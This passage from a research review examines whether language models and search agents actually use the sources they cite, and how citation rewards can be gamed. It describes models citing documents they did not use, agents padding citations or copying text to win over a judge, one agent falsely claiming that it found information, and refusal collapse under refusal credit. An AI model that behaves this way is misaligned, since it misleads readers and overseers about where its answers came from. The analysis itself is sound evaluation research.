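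None of the agents clearly improved on the original model, and most differences were small enough to be chance. The exception was R-Search on RAGTruth, which did 3.0 points worse (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8), but this difference was not significant with looser counting or with passages from other questions.

The result makes sense, since the rewards did not depend on which passage the model cited. The study could reliably detect a change of about 7 points or more, half the original model's rate on NQ, so it rules out a large improvement but not a moderate one. It also gave every model the same five passages instead of letting the agents search. This makes the comparison fair, but the agents may cite differently when they choose what to read. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the original model, so the two were not scored on quite the same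 questions. The study cannot isolate the effect of the rewards, because no comparison model had the same training data without reinforcement learning.

### Why 57% became 14%

The control does not explain the gap between the two studies. Both the 57% and the 14% come from the version of the test in which the model had not cited the passage before, and the control subtracts nothing in that version. The control would also be close to zero for Command R+, unless that model's answers varied a lot between runs.

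Differences in scoring explain part of the gap between the studies. Wallat and colleagues discarded tests in which the phrase did not appear again, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every test. Dividing Wallat and colleagues' 273 citations by all 702 tests lowers their rate from 57% to 39%, which removes up to 18 of the 43 percentage points between the studies.

The limit of one citation per sentence probably explains much of the rest. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered document and keep the others, as it did with Nixon's speech. Qwen, limited to one citation, had to replace a source that supported its sentence with the altered document, which is stronger evidence of a bad citation.

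The results for random documents fit this explanation. On the same collection of questions, Command R+ cited an altered random document in 12% of the counted tests, and Qwen did so in 11% of all tests. The gap is therefore almost entirely in citations of relevant documents, which a model might easily add as a second or third source for the same claim. However, the studies also differed in model size, search method and choice of planted words. Repeating the test on Qwen with several citations allowed would show how much the limit matters.

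Khan and Bhuyan also point out a second way to interpret their result. They told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the answer, so citing it might count as following instructions too literally. They did not read a sample of cases to see how often this interpretation fits.

### Changing the facts in the documents

A more direct test of reliance is to change the answer in the documents and see whether the model's answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, while one that repeats the original one has relied on memory. They discarded answers that gave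 neither.

| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they answered from the passages, so readers could not tell from the citations whether a model had used the documents.

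The rates depend on how the test is designed. When Abbas and colleagues moved the date by only 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, the rate was 16.3%, perhaps because the false date was so implausible that the model rejected it. An earlier version of the test left the original date in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

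The test also creates a conflict between the model's memory and the documents, which usually agree. A model that still gives the original date after the documents are changed relies on its memory over the documents in that conflict, but it might have taken the date from the documents if they had been correct. When memory and documents agree, both may contribute to the answer, and it is not obvious that either one is the sole source.

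Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers given from memory with an entailment model, which did no better than chance. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written, but their test does not fit this explanation well. After the substitution, none of the passages contained the original date, so a good support check should have rejected every answer that repeated it. The failure shows that this entailment model did not reliably detect wrong dates. With unaltered documents, the same answers would often have had real support, and even a perfect entailment model would have passed them.

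### What happens inside the model

To study what leads a model to cite, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts made the model more likely to open a citation bracket.

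For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the activity at the word "Uganda" had a strong effect, even though the question was identical in both runs. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important parts. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites largely because the same name appears in the question and the document, and that the decision to cite may run in parallel with producing the answer. The second conclusion is tentative because they did not trace how the model produced the answer. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single short document.

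A simpler approach would be to ask the model where its answer came from, as Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did in *Context or Knowledge* with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. After a model had answered, they removed or replaced the document in its stored internal state, and its report about the source never changed. When they instead copied in the stored state of the question and answer from a run that had reported the other source, the report always changed to match.

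The models therefore keep some trace of how they answered, which a system might use to label answers that came from memory. But the trace may only indicate that a relevant document was available. The experiment also included only runs in which the model had initially reported the expected source, so it does not show how reliable such reports are in general.

### Does it matter whether the model used the source?

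A post-rationalised citation works just as well for readers who only want to confirm a claim. People cite this way too. A doctor may write down a familiar dose and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody would call the reference false. On this view, post-rationalised citations are not a failure as long as they support their sentences.

When the retrieved documents disagree, a model that picks a source to fit its answer can mislead even a reader who checks the citation. Suppose a model learned an outdated dose of 20 mg in training. Four of the five retrieved documents give the current dose of 10 mg, and one old document gives 20 mg. The model writes "20 mg" and cites the old document. Citation recall and precision are perfect, and a reader who opens the source finds the same dose. A model that relied on all five documents would probably have given the current dose or mentioned the disagreement.

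Whether a model used the source it cites also matters to the people who maintain the documents. If a hospital corrects a dose in its database, it expects the model's answers to change. A model that answers from memory may keep giving the old dose while citing the corrected page, as the models did with dates in the test by Abbas and colleagues. *ContextCite* gives another reason, which is that when a model misreads a fact, no source supports its statement, but knowing which passage it used would help someone find and correct the mistake.

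Wallat and colleagues want users to be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources. Whether the model used those sources matters mainly to readers who do not open them, because they have to assume that the answer came from them. A reader who checks a credible source and finds that it supports the sentence has good evidence, however the model arrived at the sentence. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of misleading citations on people's trust still needs testing.

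They argue that a statement from memory should have no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. Leaving out the citation would remove a link that readers could use to verify the statement. With a label, a system could say that it answered from memory and still point to a document that agrees, which would serve both readers who want to verify the statement and those who want to know where it came from. Qwen2.5-14B did something similar without being asked. In about a quarter of the substitution test cases, it reported the altered value from the passage, gave the value it remembered, and said the source seemed wrong.

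### What presence grading would do

If a grader counts citations, a model that answers from memory and cites all five retrieved documents scores five times as high as one that uses and cites only one. Presence grading should therefore teach a model to cite documents it did not use, especially those that share words with the answer. A model trained this way should also cite altered documents more often in the planting test.

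It is less clear whether the model would also answer from memory more often. Counting citations neither encourages nor discourages reading the documents. If training also rewards correct answers, reading them still increases the reward whenever the model's memory is unreliable.

No study appears to have tested these predictions directly. The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan examined earned nothing for citations, so their results only show what happens when a reward ignores citations. Neither Wallat and colleagues nor Abbas and colleagues varied a model's training reward. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same documents, one rewarded only for correct answers and the other also for each citation. If the second copy cited planted documents more often but still changed its answers when the facts in the documents changed, the reward would have affected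 how it cites without making it rely more on memory.

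## Rewards that pay for support instead of presence

A developer can remove the reward for unused or irrelevant sources by making the score depend on what the sources contain. Menick and colleagues at DeepMind took this approach in 2022, when they used human preferences to train GopherCite, a model that backs its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but people had to judge whether it supported the answer. Recent designs mostly use a language model to make that judgment.

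### Crediting every step of a search

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on long puzzles. One puzzle starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations, leads through a hospital, a city and a highway, and asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for correct answers found the right one (the St. Lawrence Parks Commission) using just the last few clues. It never identified the charity or the hospital, and in its reasoning it guessed that the city was Ottawa or St. Paul, when it was Kingston, Ontario.

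Their Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) give extra credit for working through all the clues. Before training, a language model splits each puzzle into single statements, with blanks for the unknown names. Once the agent has answered, a judge applies three tests to each statement:

1. The answer names everything the statement refers to.
2. The web pages cited in the answer support the statement with those names filled in.
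3. Other supported statements connect it to the final answer.

The rubric score is the share of statements that pass all three tests, and the reward is

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (rubric score ÷ highest rubric score in the group),

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose a puzzle has ten clues and the best answer in the group supports nine. A correct answer that supports three earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 3/9 = 0.8, and a wrong answer earns nothing, however good its sources. But if no answer in the group supports more than three clues, a correct answer that supports three earns the full 1.0.

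The table gives the 4-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy on four tests of difficult web searches.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 28.7% |
| CaRR | 36.6% |
| CaRR without the naming test | 34.3% |
| CaRR without the connection test | 31.9% |
| CaRR, with rubric credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Without the connection test, agents learned to find names that matched a single clue but were unrelated to the answer. Giving rubric credit to wrong answers did slightly worse than ignoring citations.

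Accuracy is a poor measure of citation quality. To assess the citations, Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of a larger agent on puzzles of about ten clues each that all three had solved.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Correct answers only | CaRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Clues that the cited pages support | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Supported clues that connect to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

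Training on correct answers alone reduced support, and CaRR raised it slightly above its starting level. But each cited page supported about 1.5 clues after either kind of training, so the CaRR agent seems to have supported more clues by citing more pages, not by choosing better ones.

CaRR would still give full marks to some bad citations. The judge pools the text of all the cited pages, so swapping two citation markers does not change the score. An invented address adds no text to the pool, but it does not lower the score either. The agent can also cite pages it does not need, although CaRR limits this by reading at most 20 addresses per answer.

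The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 95.1% of 164 statements, all from ten answers the agent wrote before reinforcement learning. The check therefore does not show whether the judge stayed as accurate after the agent trained against it.

### Paying for coverage and charging for padding

Another team, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, penalised unnecessary citations directly. Their agent searched Wikipedia to answer questions that require several facts, then listed the passages it relied on. For each question, a judge had a list of the facts needed. It gave the answer a coverage score, based on how many of those facts appeared in the cited passages, and a redundancy score for citations that were irrelevant or repeated another one. Redundancy ranges from 0 for a clean list to 1 when more than about half of the citations are unnecessary. The three parts then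 combine as

advantage = 2 × correctness + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy,

after converting each to a standard score within the group of answers.

Suppose the agent retrieves ten passages, two of which contain the facts needed. It writes four answers, all correct, so correctness makes no difference.

| Answer | Coverage | Redundancy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the two needed passages | 1 | 0 | +3.6 |
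| Cites all ten passages | 1 | 1 | +1.3 |
| Cites one needed passage | 0.5 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Cites the other needed passage | 0.5 | 0 | −2.4 |

The precise answer earns the highest reward, but training would also reinforce the answer that cites everything. An agent that cannot tell which passages matter would therefore still benefit from citing all of them. In this example, training would discourage citing everything only if the weight on redundancy exceeded about 1.7.

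The penalty also applies to useful corroboration. If two clinical trials report the same result, the second counts as redundant. ALCE, by design, does not penalise a second source that supports the sentence on its own. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write and answer peer reviews, uses a cruder limit, penalising more than 3.5 citations per source. This would penalise a model that cites the same few sources many times, but not one that cites many irrelevant sources once each.

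It is unclear how much the coverage and redundancy scores helped, because the main experiments varied the credit for refusing to answer and not the citation scores. The method also needs a list of the facts behind each answer, which exists for these test questions but not for most questions people ask. The agent lists its citations at the end, so the judge cannot tell which claim each one is meant to support.

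### Rewarding the use of evidence

Neither of these rewards tests whether the agent used its sources. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, tried to reward that use directly. They found that agents trained on correct answers and well-formed searches often ignored what the searches returned. When they replaced a search result with the single word "content", one such agent still wrote that it had found the information. Their own agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. *Proof-of-Use* describes this contrast as consistent across questions but gives no rates.

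In their system, every retrieved passage has a number. After each search, the agent must say whether the results helped and, if so, cite the passages that did. If the overall format is valid, the reward is the average of three parts.

The identifier part gives +1 for each step in which the declaration is complete and consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise. On its own, this part checks only for presence and existence, so an agent gets full marks if it cites passage 1 after every search without reading it, or if it calls every search unhelpful and cites nothing.

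The second part turns the substitution tests described earlier into a reward. If the agent called the results helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated subject and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, while an agent that says "helpful" regardless of the passages gets 0. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the program replaces a passage with text that a language model wrote to sound relevant, and rewards a rise in the probability of "helpful".

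This makes automatic citing earn less reward, but it tests only the agent's declaration of whether the passages helped. An agent could read the passages to make that declaration and then answer from memory. It could also pass by checking only the topic, calling the article on sugar maples helpful for a question about drought but not once the text was about tax law. Rewarding the agent for accepting relevant-sounding text may even make it more willing to trust false claims, since text can sound relevant without being true.

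The last part scores the final answer:

answer score = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness.

GPT-4o-mini judges how well the cited passages support the answer, which topic-matching does not measure. The support score is 0 if no step had a valid declaration. However, the weight α shrinks as the agent's accuracy improves, so support counts for less. If α fell from 0.9 to 0.1, support would drop from 30% of the total reward to about 3%.

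Late in training, an agent could therefore still score well without using its sources. Suppose it cites valid passages, always calls them helpful, and answers correctly from memory. If the passages happen to support the answer, it earns (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. An agent that uses its sources and earns 0.7 for sensitivity gets 0.90. The higher score is a real incentive to use the evidence, but an agent can earn most of the reward without doing so.

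Ma and colleagues' agent answered an average of 67.4% of questions correctly across seven sets, compared with 60.2% for an agent with the same tools that was rewarded only for format and correct answers. Their agent was also trained on examples by GPT-5, which may explain part of the gap, although an agent trained only on those examples scored just 41.9%. Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed. As with CaRR, these results mostly concern whether the answers were right, and they do not include an error rate for the citations.

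### Matching the source a human author chose

A developer doesn't need a support judge if the right source is known in advance. *ATTRICITE* gives its model a point only for selecting the paper that a passage's author cited. The model can't pad its citations because it selects only one paper.

On 299 new passages, training raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The paper the author had cited appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%, and when it appeared, the model selected it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. An extra 0.1 points whenever the cited paper appeared in the results did not help. With this bonus, accuracy reached only 52.0% after training on 350 passages, and the bonus made no clear difference with 1,000 passages.

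How well the author's choice of citation works as a proxy depends on what the developer wants. A review compared each of 100 passages with the paper its author had cited.

| Relationship of the cited paper to the passage | Passages |
|---|---|
| Directly supports it | 68 |
| Partly supports it | 5 |
| Gives background | 20 |
| Is only related | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 |

For about a third of these passages, the model would therefore earn the full point for a paper that does not fully support the text. This is reasonable if the aim is to credit the work an author had in mind, but not if a reader needs evidence for the claim. Since authors sometimes copy references without reading them, even a perfect match doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the source.

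The reward also rejects some good citations. For 15 of the 100 passages, reviewers found a plausible alternative, which would score 0. One test passage credits FlashAttention, a method for speeding up language models, with using GPU memory more efficiently. The passage originally cited the paper on the method's second version. The model chose the original FlashAttention paper, whose title describes the method as memory-efficient, and scored 0. *ATTRICITE* treats this as a genuine error because the versions differ, but many readers would accept the model's choice.

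### When the judge rejects good citations

A support judge can also reject a citation that does support its sentence. When the judge's verdict is the reward, these false rejections can change how the model writes.

Suppose a citation earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and loses 2 if the judge rejects it, while an uncited sentence scores 0. If the judge wrongly rejects a share *a* of good citations, the expected score of a good citation is

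(1 − a) − 2a = 1 − 3a.

Now suppose the false-alarm rate depends on how the sentence is written. A judge easily recognises a near-copy of the source, is less reliable with a paraphrase, and often fails when the evidence is split between two sources. The rates below are invented, but earlier tests of entailment models found the same weakness with claims that combine sources.

| Sentence with a good citation | Wrongly rejected | Expected score |
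|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the source | 2% | 0.94 |
| Paraphrase | 20% | 0.40 |
| Combination of two sources | 40% | −0.20 |

All three sentences are adequately supported, but the policy gets more than twice as much reward for copying as for paraphrasing. It would also score better by leaving the combined sentence uncited, or by replacing it with two copied sentences that don't state the connection. If the judge wrongly rejected 20% of good citations regardless of wording, every good citation would have an expected score of 0.40 and copying would have no advantage. A developer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate for each kind of sentence, not just the average.

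A judge's instructions can strengthen this pressure. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to its source. A judge that applies this literally will score near-copies above paraphrases, even paraphrases it interprets correctly. The citation reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* is 0.6 times an F1 score for content plus 0.4 times a score for structure, so a perfectly structured answer with no supported statements would still receive 0.4.

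The experiments above provide little evidence on copying because they mostly reward short answers or the choice of a paper, and the question usually requires copying a name exactly. Copying is a greater risk in long reports, where readers want the agent to compare and connect its sources. Rewarding the usefulness of the whole report would help, because a string of copied sentences seldom answers the question well.

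### Restricting sources and crediting "none found"

A program can remove invented addresses, without training the model or using a judge, by deleting any citation whose address the agent has not opened. This is stricter than allowing any address that a search returned, because the agent may have seen only a short extract of that page. Neither rule checks whether the page supports the claim, and an agent could satisfy the stricter one by opening a page and ignoring it.

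Restricting a model to retrieved sources can also lead it to cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim instead of inventing one. In *ATTRICITE*, the model could select only papers that its searches returned, but for almost a third of passages the right paper was never among them. The model could not earn credit by reporting this, and a wrong selection scored the same as no selection. A product with this restriction should therefore let the agent say that it found no source, and its evaluators should score that answer above a bad citation.

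If that credit becomes part of the training reward, its size matters. Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave agents 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed credit for replying that there was not enough information. A credit of just 0.05 led an agent with no prior training on example searches to refuse 99.9% of questions. Refusing earned a small reward every time, while a correct answer required several successful searches.

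Training on examples first prevented this collapse, but a fixed credit still made the agent refuse too many questions it could have answered. Their solution was to adjust the credit to each question's difficulty:

credit = 1 − p^0.2,

where *p* is how often an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. Under this formula, refusing pays only when the chance of a correct answer is below about one in four. Another term lowers the credit if the agent refuses more often than expected. The table gives results per 1,000 questions for agents that had trained on examples.

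| Credit for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| Adjusted | 529 | 192 | 279 |

The adjusted credit prevented 157 wrong answers but also lost 23 correct ones, while the fixed credit prevented about as many wrong answers and lost 64 correct ones. But the citation scores in the same reward discourage refusing, because a refusal that cites nothing gets 0 for coverage, which has the largest weight in the formula.

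These results concern whole questions with known answers. It is harder to credit a research agent for writing "no source found" next to a single sentence in its report, because the grader often has no way to check whether a source exists. If the credit is too generous, the agent can earn it by giving up early. The grader could require a minimum number of searches, but the agent could meet that requirement with searches that were unlikely to succeed.

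### Short training runs

The teams that designed the rewards also measured all the gains. None of the four main studies reports a test by an outside group, or a long training run to check whether the reward eventually stops working. The CaRR experiment updated the model about 420 times, judging by its batch size. The refusal experiment made roughly 90 updates, and *ATTRICITE* selected its final model after 475.

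Reward hacking can take time to develop, so it may not show up in short runs. In Goyal's experiment with existence rewards, the share of failed references fell for 750 steps, then began to rise. CaRR, Proof-of-Use and the coverage reward all depend on language models as judges, so a longer run would give the policy more opportunities to exploit the judges' mistakes. To detect this, researchers would have to keep training well past the point where accuracy levels off and check new citations by hand along the way. *ATTRICITE* is less exposed to this problem because its reward compares the selected paper with a recorded one. A longer run could still teach its model to favour papers that authors habitually cite, whether or not those papers support the passage.
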